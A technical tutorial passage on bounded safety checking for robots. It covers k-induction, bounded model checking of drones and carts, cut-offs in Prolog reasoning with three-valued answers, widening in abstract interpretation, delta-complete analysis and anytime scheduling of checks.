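The real cart never has a charge of 2 or 1. The first two attempts fail only because the step doesn't exclude those unreachable states. The third attempt proves that the cart is safe forever by looking only three steps ahead instead of ten.

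If the model has a lap counter, there is no longest route to cover, but the argument for k = 3 still holds because the counter adds no way to reach charge 2.

The proof fails if the cart can also wait for a step without using any charge. The charges 1, 1, 1, 0 are then a counterexample to the induction step for k = 3, and a longer wait gives one for any larger k. Sheeran and colleagues solve this by considering only paths that never repeat a state. In a finite model, this restriction guarantees that k-induction eventually gives an answer. But comparing every pair of states on a path makes the formula much larger, and k can be as large as the completeness threshold. If the model also contains a clock that ticks while the cart waits, no state repeats and the restriction doesn't help.

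The designer can then prove a stronger condition, that the charge is always at least 3. This works here with k = 1, although it wasn't enough for the cart that counted its laps. A cart with charge 3 either waits or recharges, and a cart with more can't drop below 3 in one lap. The failed attempts help the designer find this condition because they show which unreachable states it has to exclude.

Sheeran and colleagues were surprised that most of their hardware examples needed only a small k, but *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* notes that proving general safety properties by induction seems to be challenging in practice. Sheeran and colleagues also found that failed attempts took much longer than successful ones, so starting with the smallest k and working up is slow. For a robot with a deadline, it makes sense to find a suitable k at design time and start from there.

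### A drone and every permitted obstacle

The formula can also treat the robot's surroundings as unknowns. In an ordinary test, engineers place some obstacles, simulate the mission, then move the obstacles and repeat. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues instead use a solver to search over the positions and sizes of the obstacles within given ranges, so one query covers every possible arrangement.

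The drone moves on a three-dimensional grid. Its state consists of its position, its battery level and a mission phase such as take-off or landing. Each move uses the same amount of charge. The policy, which is fixed before the check, is to head for the destination, climb one cell if an obstacle is in the way, and step sideways to avoid a no-fly zone. The solver looks for an arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones in which this policy breaks a safety rule or fails to land at the destination within K steps.

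Ul Ain and colleagues tested up to four obstacles and four no-fly zones on grids with 25 to 125 cells per side. In one example, on a grid with 100 cells per side, two obstacles and two zones had to lie well away from the route, and the solver proved that no such arrangement could cause a violation within 30 steps. In another, with two obstacles, one zone and a horizon of 14 steps, the zone could lie across the route, and the solver found a violation in 0.41 seconds. The slowest reported query took 16.43 seconds, with four obstacles and four zones on the largest grid.

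Sixteen seconds is fine before take-off, but far too slow for a drone already flying towards a crane. The model also treats obstacles as stationary and leaves out speed and wind. It checks safety only at the grid positions the drone visits, not between them.

That last limitation may matter in the 30-step example. In the model, the drone moves at most one cell in each direction per step, but the example lists its positions along one stretch as 0, 4, 16 and 28. The list may leave out steps. If the drone does move 12 cells in a step, the check could miss an obstacle 2 to 4 cells wide that lies between two positions.

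### Short plans on a small robot

A much smaller model can make the check fast enough to run while the robot drives. In *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023), Chandler and colleagues used a wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer. Their earlier system for a simulated car used Spin, a general-purpose model checker. Spin took about 3 seconds to compile a model and then about 20 milliseconds to verify it, so they wrote a small checker that runs on the robot.

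The robot normally drives straight ahead. When the scanner detects an obstacle, the program works through these steps:

1. Lay out a few possible sequences of manoeuvres, made up of 90-degree turns and straight stretches.
2. Use the laser readings to mark which of the resulting positions are free of obstacles.
3. Ask the checker to prove that no sequence ends in a free position from which the robot can drive straight on.
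4. If the proof fails, use the counterexample as the plan.

This checker searches for a path to a desired outcome, whereas most search for a path to an unwanted one. The model stays small because it contains only the positions that matter for the next few manoeuvres, not a map of the whole room. In the two trials described, updating the model and finding a plan took 9.22 and 10.87 milliseconds.

In *Model Checking for Trustworthy Reasoning in Autonomous Driving*, Chandler (2025) measured the times for plans of different lengths, counting the return to straight driving as a step. The deadline was 100 milliseconds.

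| Steps in the plan | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.64 ms | 14.09 ms |
| 3 | 7.66 ms | 12.15 ms |
| 4 | 11.49 ms | 21.61 ms |

Chandler also compared the robot with one that could react only to the nearest obstacle. In a dead end, the robot with the checker took significantly shorter paths. It had no collisions in 45 runs, while the simpler robot had three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the robots roamed freely for two five-minute periods, the simpler one collided six times and once got stuck in a dead end for 89 seconds, while the one with the checker had no collisions. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) adds experiments showing that the method also works on other platforms.

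These are good results for such a cheap computer, but they depend on the model being tiny and the obstacles standing still. The 2023 version also assumes that the way back is clear when the robot is boxed in. That is usually true if the robot has just come from there, but not if someone has followed it into the dead end.

### Limiting seconds instead of steps

Limiting how many seconds ahead a check looks doesn't make every check finite. In a model with continuous time, a robot could change modes after half a second, again a quarter of a second later, then an eighth, and so on, changing modes infinitely often within one second.

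Brihaye and colleagues proved that this isn't a problem if each quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits and never falls except when the model resets it, and if the rules compare quantities only with fixed numbers. Stopwatch models meet these conditions.

The proof shows that if a model can reach some mode within the time limit, it can also do so with a limited number of mode changes. The time limit therefore leads to a completeness threshold, and the check becomes a finite formula about real numbers. The speed of the timers limits some of these mode changes. Suppose a model has three timers that it resets whenever they reach 1 second, and none runs faster than real time. Each timer needs at least a second between resets, so at most 180 resets can happen in 60 seconds. Limiting the other mode changes takes a longer argument, which replaces long stretches of a run with shorter ones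 that end in the same state.

Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata*, showed that the time-bounded reachability problem they studied is NEXPTIME-complete, so solving it is very slow in the worst case. They also computed the states reachable within a time limit for two models on which the usual computation never ends.

The conditions exclude some ordinary robots. A battery level both rises and falls, and if a model allows both, safety is undecidable in general, even with a time limit. Recording two totals that only rise, the charge taken in and the charge used, doesn't get round this. The cart's battery is empty when the charge used exceeds the charge taken in by 13, and testing for that requires comparing the two totals. Brihaye and colleagues proved that allowing such comparisons also makes the problem undecidable.

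*On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata* (Krishna, Manasa and Trivedi, 2014) studies models in which a routine can call other routines or itself. A call can share a clock with the routine that made it or work on a copy, in which case the original returns to its old value when the call ends. With five or more clocks, whether a given state can be reached is undecidable, even within a time limit. The problem becomes decidable if each call either shares all its clocks or copies all of them.

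Real controllers change modes only a finite number of times in a second. If a cart makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, it makes at most 600 in a minute, so a time limit is also a limit on steps. The designer should include the minimum interval between decisions in the model.

The motion between decisions can still be hard to check. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (Kundu, Sarkar and Ray, 2025) limits both the number of mode changes and the time spent in each mode. Its models include motion in which the rate of change depends on the current state, as when a cart slows more quickly the faster it rolls. Exact formulas for such motion contain functions like exponentials, and no algorithm can solve all of these formulas. Kundu and colleagues therefore compute an over-approximation of the states the system can reach. Other tools accept a small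 numerical error.

### Where the horizon should end

Suppose a cart is driving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 1.3 metres away. Like the cart in the braking proof, it needs 1 metre to stop. The planner proposes to keep the same speed, and the checker looks half a second ahead. In that time the cart covers 1 metre without touching anything, so the plan passes. But after following the plan, the cart is 0.3 metres from the wall and can't stop in time.

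To prevent this, the checker needs a condition on the last state. Let S be a set of allowed states in which the robot can remain for as long as necessary, such as standing still in a parking bay. The last part of the formula becomes

F(s₀) ∨ F(s₁) ∨ … ∨ F(sₖ) ∨ ¬S(sₖ)

where ¬ means "not". A plan now also fails if it might end outside S. If the formula has no solution, the robot avoids every forbidden state for k steps and can then stay safe by remaining in S.

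For the cart, the plan to check is "drive for one more decision cycle, then brake to a standstill". After one 0.1-second cycle at full acceleration, the cart is moving at 2.1 m/s and needs another 1.05 seconds to stop. The horizon must therefore be at least 1.15 seconds, which rounds up to 12 steps of 0.1 seconds. While the cart drives, the checker examines the same kind of plan for the next cycle. If that plan passes, the cart drives on, and if it fails, the cart falls back on the braking manoeuvre already checked. Checks that look just over a second ahead can therefore keep the cart from hitting the wall for a whole shift.

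The states that belong in S depend on the robot. The delivery cart can't stay in the corridor forever, because its battery will run out. Its horizon has to reach the charger, which is at least five steps from door 5. A drone can't hover forever either, so it has to land. Ul Ain and colleagues require the drone to land within the horizon, and in their model a landed drone never moves again. So when their solver finds no violation, the drone is also safe at all later times, although they claim only "bounded correctness".

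The plans in Chandler's experiments end with a weaker guarantee. The robot has free space ahead and some time to plan again, but it might not find another plan. Once, it needed three plans in a row to escape a dead end, and Chandler notes that it could still get trapped in some situations. That is tolerable for a slow robot that can stop, but would not be for a drone.

A longer horizon can make the check too strict. A forklift with a top speed of 1.5 m/s can be anywhere within 1.5 metres of its present position after one second, and anywhere within 15 metres after ten. A checker that looks ten seconds ahead and allows for every position the forklift could reach will reject almost every plan in a busy warehouse. The best starting point is usually the shortest horizon that always reaches S under the worst conditions the robot may meet. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking power, stopping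 from 2.1 m/s takes 2.1 seconds and the horizon must grow from 12 steps to 22. If the designer forgets to extend it but the model uses the reduced braking power, the check will reject the plan because the cart is still moving at step 12. Without the condition on the last state, the check could pass a plan that drives the cart into the wall.

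## Cutting off logical inference without approving what was never checked

A horizon limits how many steps of a plan the checker examines, but the checker may never finish even a single step if its hazard reasoner uses a language as expressive as Prolog. A designer who can't express the hazards in a decidable language therefore has to limit the reasoning itself. The checker could then wrongly treat a search that was cut off as one that finished and found no hazard.

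### What to limit

The designer can limit the elapsed time, the number of inferences, the depth of the proof, or the size of the terms. A term is an expression that the reasoner builds, such as lap(lap(start)) for the situation after two laps.

A limit on clock time matches the robot's deadline, which is in seconds, but it makes the verdict depend on how fast the processor is and what else it is doing. A check that barely finishes in time on the developer's workstation may time out on the robot. Timers are also imprecise, usually to no better than several tens of milliseconds according to SICStus' *10.41 Meta-Call with Limit on Execution Time*, a manual page for a commercial Prolog system. In the forum post *`call_with_time_limit/2` Not Enforcing Time Limit as Expected*, a user set a one-second limit on a program that spent most of its time paused, and the program ran for eight seconds.

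Inference limits give much more reproducible results than time limits, which is why another user recommended one when Dechter (2015) asked about time limits in *backtrackable call_with_time_limit/2*. SWI-Prolog, a free Prolog system, counts one inference each time a program calls a rule or goes back to it for another answer. But SWI-Prolog's *4.9 Meta-Call Predicates* warns that an expensive built-in operation such as sorting also counts as one. The program that paused for eight seconds used only 169 inferences, so a limit of 1,000 wouldn't have stopped it either. Counts also differ between debugging and normal mode, and they don't carry over to other Prolog systems. Schimpf (2002), in *Re: number of logical inference*, noted that there is no generally accepted definition of a logical inference.

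Proof depth is the number of calls nested inside one another. A depth limit doesn't stop every search, because some built-in commands can repeat forever without going deeper. A limit on term size depends only on the rules and facts, not on the software that runs them.

| Limit | Same verdict on every machine? | Does it always stop the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | No | Yes, but sometimes late |
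| Inference count | Only with the same Prolog system and settings | Yes, unless one built-in operation runs for a long time |
| Proof depth | Only with the same Prolog system | No |
| Term size | Yes | Yes, in combination with tabling, a method described below |

A robot with a deadline still needs a time limit on its safety checks. But if the designer sets the term limit low enough, the checks will rarely run out of time, and engineers can reproduce almost every verdict in the lab.

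### How a cut-off turns into an approval

Suppose a robot is about to start an oven that must not contain metal. A metal spoon is in a bowl, the bowl is in a box, and the box is in the oven:

```
metal(spoon).
in(spoon, bowl).
in(bowl, box).
in(box, oven).

inside(X,Y) :- in(X,Y).
inside(X,Y) :- in(X,Z), inside(Z,Y).

hazard(M)  :- metal(X), inside(X,M).
approve(M) :- \+ hazard(M).
```

The symbol "\\+" is Prolog's "not". It succeeds if the search for a proof fails, which logicians call *negation as failure*. This is correct only if the search was complete.

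Now suppose the reasoner treats every call below a certain depth as a failure. With a limit of 4 levels, counted from the hazard query, this happens:

- **Level 1:** hazard(oven). The spoon is metal, so the reasoner needs to know whether it is inside the oven.
- **Level 2:** inside(spoon, oven). The spoon is in the bowl.
- **Level 3:** inside(bowl, oven). The bowl is in the box.
- **Level 4:** inside(box, oven). The reasoner has to look up whether the box is in the oven.
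- **Level 5:** in(box, oven). This fact is on the list, but the call is too deep, so it fails.

All the calls above it also fail, including hazard(oven). The "not" turns this failure into a success, so the checker approves the plan and the robot starts the oven with the spoon inside.

With a limit of 5, the reasoner finds the last fact and the checker rejects the plan. Raising the limit has changed the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe". But 5 is not always enough, because if someone puts the spoon in a bag first, the proof needs 6 levels.

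Grosof and Swift (2013) report in *Radial Restraint* that the main approach in practice was to set a limit like this and treat whatever the reasoner had not inferred by then as false. They point out that this is unsound as soon as another conclusion depends on something being false. The error can also be a false alarm. If a sealed jar counts as hazardous unless it has a vent, and the limit stops the reasoner before it finds the vent, the reasoner reports a hazard that doesn't exist. So a designer can't assume that a cut-off always errs on the side of caution.

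To correct the error, the call at level 5 must return a third truth value, *undefined*, instead of failing. The reasoner has no other way to prove that the box is in the oven, so inside(box, oven) is undefined too, and so is every call up to hazard(oven). The negation of an undefined statement is also undefined, so the checker returns "unknown".

| Depth limit | Reasoner that fails at the limit | Reasoner with a third value |
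|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safe (wrong) | Unknown |
| 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

If there is no metal object in the kitchen, the search fails at level 2, long before the limit, and both reasoners correctly approve the plan.

SWI-Prolog's depth-limited call fails if the search ended without a proof and returns "depth_limit_exceeded" if the search hit the limit. But a programmer who only tests whether the reasoner proved a hazard will treat both results as "no hazard" and may approve a plan whose check was cut off.

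### Searches that can end without a limit

Many endless searches only repeat themselves, and a reasoner can stop them without losing any answers. The most useful method is *tabling*, in which the reasoner stores each query and the answers it finds in a table. If a query comes up again, even with different variable names, the reasoner uses the stored answers instead of starting a new search.

This is enough to fix the cleaning robot's search for a connection between its dock and the nursery. The reasoner queries which places connect to the dock and finds the corridor. It then reaches the same query with a new variable name, which is where ordinary Prolog starts to loop. With tabling, it takes "corridor" from the table and looks for a door that leads onward. There is none, so no new answers can appear, and the reasoner marks the query as complete. The nursery is not among the answers, and because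 the search has finished, negation as failure can safely conclude that the dock does not connect to it.

According to SWI-Prolog's *tabling.doc*, tabling always ends with correct results if the terms stay within a fixed size and the program is *pure*, meaning that it has no side effects and no commands that cut a search short. Cutting a search short can leave a table incomplete, so that later queries miss answers, which could include hazards.

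Basic tables also aren't updated when facts change. If the reasoner has stored that the oven contains no metal and someone then puts a metal spoon in it, the stored answer is wrong. *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (Kifer and Swift, 2026) describes a reasoner that updates its tables automatically.

Tabling also fails when a question has infinitely many answers. If a building has a circular corridor, there are infinitely many routes from the dock to the lift, since the robot can go round any number of times. A reasoner that tries to list them all will run out of memory. The designer can tell it to keep only the shortest route, or ask only whether a route exists.

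*Loop elimination* is a simpler method. The reasoner fails a branch when it reaches a statement identical to one it is still trying to prove further up. A depth limit also makes branches fail, but in ordinary Prolog loop elimination loses no answers. If the proof of a statement contains another proof of the same statement, the inner proof is enough on its own.

*Efficient Description Logic Reasoning in Prolog* (Lukácsy and Szeredi, 2009) uses loop elimination in DLog, a system that translates ontologies into Prolog programs. The paper proves that every query terminates and returns exactly the right answers, provided that the facts are consistent and different names stand for different objects. The proof relies on the restricted form of the translated rules, which never leave more than two variables open at once. Loop elimination wouldn't help the cleaning robot, because each new call contains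 a new variable, so it is not identical to the one before.

A designer can also prove in advance that a set of rules always terminates. Marchiori, in *Practical Methods for Proving Termination of General Logic Programs*, does this by giving every statement a number so that each rule leads only from higher numbers to lower ones. In one example, a robot moves three blocks, and the rules determine where each block is after a list of moves. After five moves, "this place is clear" has the number 18. It depends on whether the place is occupied (17), which depends on where the blocks are (16), which depends on the situation after four moves (at most 15). The numbers can't drop below zero, so the search must end. The argument works even though the rules contain "not", but it requires a list of moves of known length.

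### Marking what lies beyond the limit

Some rules build larger and larger terms, and neither tabling nor loop elimination can stop them. The delivery cart's open-ended patrol is an example:

```
reach(start).
reach(lap(S)) :- reach(S).
```

The cart can reach the start, and from any situation it can reach the situation that follows one more lap. There are infinitely many true answers, so a reasoner that lists them one by one never finishes.

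Grosof and Swift's solution is *restraint*, which makes every statement beyond a chosen size undefined. Suppose the limit is a depth of 4, where "reach" counts as the first level. The reasoner finds that the cart can reach the situations after zero, one and two laps. For three or more laps, it stores a single undefined answer, reach(lap(lap(lap(X)))), where X can be anything. The cart's battery is empty after thirteen laps, which is beyond the limit, so the statement that the cart reaches that situation and its negation are both undefined. A reasoner that instead treated everything beyond the limit as false would conclude that the cart never gets that far.

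Statements within the limit follow these rules:

- A statement is true if at least one rule for it has only true conditions.
- It is false if every rule for it has a false condition, or if the rules only support one another in a circle.
- Otherwise it is undefined.

Grosof and Swift prove that every statement that comes out true or false under restraint has the same value without a limit. Raising the limit can settle some undefined statements but cannot change "true" to "false" or the other way round. In the oven example, by contrast, one more level reversed the verdict. They also prove that the search always ends if only finitely many terms fit within the limit. That number can still be very large, so a designer may prefer to limit a term's total size instead of its depth.

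*Non-Monotonic Bounded Reasoners* (Baldi and D’Asaro, 2025) proposes a family of logics in which a shallow reasoner draws conclusions that it may later withdraw, and relies on such conclusions less as its depth increases. This could suit a robot that has to guess where its owner left the keys, but a checker can't approve a plan based on a "no hazard" conclusion that it may have to withdraw.

ErgoAI combines tabling with restraint. For queries without side effects, Kifer and Swift give three guarantees:

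- If the terms in all questions and answers stay within some fixed depth, tabling alone ends with the correct answer. This covers all Datalog programs.
- If only finitely many statements are true or undefined, ErgoAI can still end with the correct answer when the questions keep growing. Take the rule "an object is hot if whatever surrounds it is hot". To find out whether a pan is hot, the reasoner asks about its surroundings, then about the surroundings of those, and so on. ErgoAI can replace questions above a certain size with a more general one, so that it only has to ask a finite number of them.
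- For any program at all, restraint makes every query end. Every "true" or "false" is then correct, but some answers may be undefined.

The last guarantee doesn't contradict the halting problem, because the reasoner may leave hard questions undecided. Designers will often need this guarantee, since no algorithm can always tell whether a program belongs to the class that Riguzzi and Swift's earlier tabling method can handle without restraint.

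ErgoAI can also limit the time for a query or the number of answers. When a query reaches such a limit, ErgoAI can add an undefined answer that covers everything it has not yet found, so that missing answers no longer count as false. A time limit makes the result depend on the machine's speed again, but a slower machine can only turn a correct verdict into "unknown", which is much less serious than approving the spoon.

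An answer can also be undefined because the rules are circular, as when one gate is open if a second is not, and the second is open if the first is not. More computing time won't resolve this. SWI-Prolog therefore has separate undefined values for limits on term size and on the number of answers. A checker can use these values to record why it returned "unknown".

Plans that introduce new objects can also make a search endless. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) prevents this by limiting both the length of a plan and the number of placeholder names for unlisted objects. With at most d steps, v variables in a rule and g variables in the goal, d·v + g placeholders are enough. For example, five steps, three variables in a rule and two in the goal require at most 17 placeholders. These limits make the search finite, but if it finds no plan, a longer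 one may still exist.

### Limits on nested beliefs

Suppose a robot handing a hot pan to a cook must not let go while the cook believes that the robot is still holding it. To plan the handover, the robot must reason about what the cook believes, and perhaps about what the cook believes about the robot's beliefs. *Epistemic planning* is planning with statements about beliefs. The *modal depth* of a statement is the number of beliefs nested inside one another, so "the cook believes that the robot has the pan" has depth 1, and "the robot believes that the cook believes that the robot has the pan" has depth 2.

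Whether a plan exists is undecidable in general. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that this holds even if the actions' preconditions have depth at most 1 and the actions change only what people know, not the physical world.

In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024) limit the planner's reasoning instead. They describe a situation as a set of possible worlds, with links that show which worlds each person considers possible. After every action, the planner replaces the situation with the smallest one that agrees with it on all statements up to depth b.

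This can lose information about deeper beliefs, so the planner tracks the depth up to which its information is still reliable. Once it has lost information, each action whose conditions have depth 1 reduces this depth by 1. If the reliable depth starts at 3 and the goal has depth 1, the planner can take two such actions. After a third, it could not determine whether it had reached the goal, so it abandons that branch.

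Bolander and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning every plan it returns reaches the goal. It is also complete within the bound: if a plan with at most u actions exists, the planner will find one when the bound b is at least c·u + o, where c is the greatest depth in the action descriptions and o is the depth of the goal. For five actions with c = 1 and o = 1, a bound of 6 is enough. If the planner keeps raising the bound, it eventually finds a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

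A designer can use this method in a safety check by making the forbidden state the goal. If the planner finds a way to reach that state, the danger is real. If it finds none within the bound, the verdict must be "unknown", because the planner may have abandoned the branch that leads there.

Raising the bound by one level of belief adds another exponential to the worst-case running time. With two people and three basic facts, Bolander and colleagues' formula gives 8 different situations at depth 0, 524,288 at depth 1, and a number with more than 315,000 digits at depth 2. The method is therefore practical mainly for small bounds, or for problems that use only a small part of the possible situations.

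A low bound can still save a lot of planning time. In one test, a person had to turn on a row of switches, each in the presence of a different supervisor, while everyone else believed nothing had happened. An ordinary planner kept track of all these beliefs, although the goal was only to have the switches on. With eight switches, the ordinary planner took 5 minutes and the depth-bounded planner took 16 seconds. With nine, the ordinary planner hit the 30-minute limit, while the depth-bounded one took 3 minutes.

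### Carrying an unknown up to the verdict

A hazard check usually combines many small queries, and the final verdict must account for any that didn't finish. The rules in the following table ensure this. A combined statement is unknown unless these rules make it true or false.

| Statement | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A is false | A is true |
| A and B | both are true | at least one is false |
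| A or B | at least one is true | both are false |
| A holds for every x | A is true for every x on a complete list | A is false for at least one x |
| A holds for some x | A is true for at least one x | A is false for every x on a complete list |

Suppose a state is hazardous if the oven contains metal or if a towel is touching the burner. The checker has ruled out the towel, but the search for metal hit its limit. Then "metal or towel" is unknown, and so is "not hazardous". A plan is safe only if every state is free of hazards, so one unknown state prevents a "safe" verdict. If the checker proves that another state is hazardous, the verdict is "unsafe", however the search for metal would have ended.

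The last two rows require a complete list because the limit may have stopped the reasoner while it was still listing objects. If the reasoner has found 100 objects in the kitchen, all harmless, but there might be a 101st, then "every object is harmless" is still unknown.

These rules are sometimes too cautious. If the checker hasn't determined whether a pan is steel, it also treats "the pan is steel or it is not steel" as unknown, although this is always true. Such cases reduce the checker's completeness somewhat but don't make it unsound.

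An unknown can also get lost between the reasoner and the rest of the robot's software. In SWI-Prolog, the three-valued "not" for tabled queries is called "tnot". If Prolog can't decide such a query, it carries on with the next command and attaches the open question to the answer as a condition. A programmer might write:

```
tnot(hazard(oven)), start(oven)
```

If it is undefined whether the oven is hazardous, Prolog will still run `start(oven)`. The designer should therefore keep motor commands out of the rules and have a separate program send them only after it receives an unconditional answer. A condition shows which query the reasoner still has to settle, so the checker can spend any remaining time on that query.

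## Cautious approximations that improve with computing time

When a logical reasoner reaches its limit, whatever it has not searched stays unknown, and often the verdict does too. A checker that works with numbers, such as positions and battery charges, can instead start by computing a rough set that covers everything the robot could do, then spend the remaining time making the set smaller. If it has to stop early, the set is less precise but still covers everything the robot could do.

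Such a set is an over-approximation, like the one that allowed for one or two units of charge per lap. If it contains no forbidden state, the plan is safe. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", so the only possible errors are false alarms. Designers often have to use over-approximations because, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), computing exact reachable sets is infeasible for nonlinear robots controlled by neural networks.

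### Guessing where an interval will stop growing

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a general method for computing over-approximations. The checker runs the plan on sets of values instead of single values. Intervals are the simplest sets to work with.

One example is the cart that recharges to 13 when its charge is exactly 3, and otherwise runs a lap that uses one unit. The interval starts as [13, 13]. After a lap the charge is 12, and the smallest interval that covers both values is [12, 13]. The next pass gives [11, 13], and the tenth gives [3, 13]. In the eleventh pass, a charge of 3 goes back up to 13, and charges from 4 to 13 go down to between 3 and 12. These values are all in the interval already, so it stops growing. The interval is now an invariant that doesn't contain 0, so the cart is always safe.

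Ten passes take little time, but a finer battery gauge could require thousands, and some intervals never stop growing. *Widening* speeds this up by guessing. In the basic form of widening, the checker drops any bound that has moved since the last pass. Here the lower bound has moved from 13 to 12, so the checker drops it, leaving "13 or less". This set is stable, but it contains 0, so the checker raises a false alarm.

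A better version moves the bound to the next value on a short list of *thresholds*. The numbers in the plan's conditions are good candidates, and this plan contains the number 3.

| Pass | No widening | Plain widening | Widening with threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [13, 13] | [13, 13] | [13, 13] |
| 1 | [12, 13] | 13 or less | [3, 13] |
| 2 | [11, 13] | Stable | Stable |
| 10 | [3, 13] | | |
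| 11 | Stable | | |
| Verdict | Safe | Unknown (false alarm) | Safe |

The threshold gives the checker the condition "at least 3", which the designer had to find by hand when k-induction got stuck. The threshold must be exactly right, because a threshold of 2 would let the interval include a cart with charge 2. That cart would run another lap and end with charge 1, so the interval would keep growing.

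The proof is easier if the cart recharges at 3 *or less*. Even after plain widening gives "13 or less", only charges from 4 to 13 lead to a lap, and they end between 3 and 12. All lower charges go up to 13. One more pass therefore shrinks the range to [3, 13], which removes the false alarm. The new rule is also better for the real cart, because under the old rule a cart that loses two units on one lap could drop from 4 to 2 and never recharge.

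Thresholds also help with the cart whose sideways error approaches 2 centimetres without reaching it. Each lap halves the error and then adds at most 1 centimetre. Suppose the checker tries a threshold of 2.5 centimetres. If the error is within that bound before a lap, it is at most 2.5/2 + 1 = 2.25 centimetres afterwards, so the bound still holds. The wall is 3 centimetres away, so the cart is safe. Any threshold from 2 up to just under 3 centimetres would have worked.

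Thresholds don't help when a robot keeps driving to new places forever, because its position has no bound. *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* handles some of these cases by measuring the robot's position relative to its next waypoint. It then treats stretches of the route that differ only by a shift or a rotation as one, so the set of relative positions can stop growing even though the robot never returns to an earlier place. The checker looks for collisions by moving this set to wherever the robot will drive and comparing it with the obstacles there.

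### Errors in the arithmetic

A robot's motion often involves sines, exponentials and differential equations, which a computer can usually only approximate. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, found a way to keep this error on the side of false alarms. The designer chooses a small number δ, such as 0.001, and the checker returns one of two answers:

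- **Safe.** The robot can't reach a forbidden state within a fixed number of mode changes and a fixed time in each mode.
- **δ-unsafe.** The robot could reach a forbidden state within those limits if the numbers in the model's conditions shifted by up to δ.

As in bounded model checking, the checker starts from a formula that is true if the robot can reach a forbidden state within the limits. Each condition in the formula has the form t > 0 or t ≥ 0, where t is an expression. Replacing the 0 in each condition with −δ, where δ > 0, gives a weaker formula that is satisfied by anything that satisfies the original. The solver proves either that the original formula is false or that the weaker one is true.

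The answer "safe" is exact because it means that the *original* formula is false. Only the answer "δ-unsafe" depends on the shifted numbers.

Suppose a cart brakes to a stop 5 millimetres from a wall, in a model that uses metres. The forbidden state is a distance of 0 or less. With δ = 0.01, the weaker formula counts anything within 1 centimetre as a collision, so "δ-unsafe" is a correct answer. "Safe" is also correct, because the cart doesn't touch the wall, so the algorithm may return either. With a small enough δ, only "safe" is correct.

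So a result of "safe" doesn't guarantee any margin. A designer who wants the cart to stay at least 1 centimetre from the wall has to define being closer than that as forbidden.

Gao and colleagues argue that a δ-unsafe system should count as unsafe anyway, since small disturbances are unavoidable in the physical world. This is reasonable if δ is about as large as the disturbances the robot will face. But δ has no units of its own, so its effect depends on the units the model uses. In a model that uses kilometres, a δ of 0.01 shifts a wall by ten metres.

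The method makes many undecidable questions decidable. Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always find one of the two answers for models with almost any function engineers use, if all quantities stay within fixed ranges and the model meets some technical conditions. The running time is still exponential in the worst case.

Their tool, dReach, took 2.4 seconds on a desktop computer to analyse a four-rotor drone with one mode change, and 13.8 seconds with three. A model of a cancer treatment took 346 seconds with δ = 0.005 and 363 seconds with δ = 0.002. On one system of just three equations, dReach didn't finish in reasonable time, although another tool, Flow*, handled it efficiently. The times for the runs that finished are acceptable before a mission but far too long for a check in every control cycle.

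### The price of not knowing the deadline

Suppose a cart is driving at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². It stops after one second, having travelled 1 metre. A checker that can't solve the equation of motion can find an upper bound on the stopping distance by dividing the second into n equal steps and assuming that the cart keeps its speed from the start of each step until the step ends.

With one step, the bound is 2 metres. With two steps, the highest speeds are 2 and 1 m/s, and the bound is 1.5 metres. Four steps give 1.25 metres and eight give 1.125. With n steps the bound is 1 + 1/n metres, which is always above the true distance. If there is a wall 1.3 metres ahead, the checker raises an alarm with one step and with two, but proves the cart safe with four. If the wall is 1.01 metres ahead, the checker needs more than 100 steps to prove the cart safe. Plans that come closer to a forbidden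 state therefore take more computing to approve.

This is an *anytime algorithm*, one whose answers improve with computing time. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) distinguishes *interruptible* algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return their current answer, from *contract* algorithms, which need their running time set in advance. A single run of the braking calculation is a contract algorithm. If it stops after 60 of 100 steps, it has no bound for the last 0.4 seconds, when the cart could still hit the wall.

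*Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) notes that contract algorithms are typically easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) credits Russell and Zilberstein (1991) with a way to make contract algorithms interruptible. The robot runs the algorithm repeatedly, with a larger time budget each time, and keeps the result of the longest finished run.

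Suppose the budgets are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 milliseconds. The runs end after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 milliseconds. If the robot needs an answer after 30 milliseconds, the last run is still going, so the robot has to use the result of the 8-millisecond run. If it had known the deadline, it could have spent all 30 milliseconds on one run, which is 3.75 times as long.

To find the worst case, note that the run with budget 2ⁱ ends at time 1 + 2 + … + 2ⁱ = 2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1. The worst moment to stop is just before the following run ends, at time 2ⁱ⁺² − 1. The longest finished run then had a budget of 2ⁱ, and the ratio of total time to useful time is almost

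(2ⁱ⁺² − 1) / 2ⁱ = 4 − 1/2ⁱ

This ratio is always below 4 but can get arbitrarily close to it. Researchers call the worst-case ratio the *acceleration ratio*, because a processor four times as fast would make up for the loss.

By the same argument, multiplying the budget by some other number b each time gives a ratio of b²/(b − 1). The ratio is smallest at b = 2, where it is 4; at b = 1.5 and b = 3 it is 4.5. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) states that no schedule can achieve a ratio below 4. No ratio holds if the interruption can come before the first run ends, so the first budget should be short.

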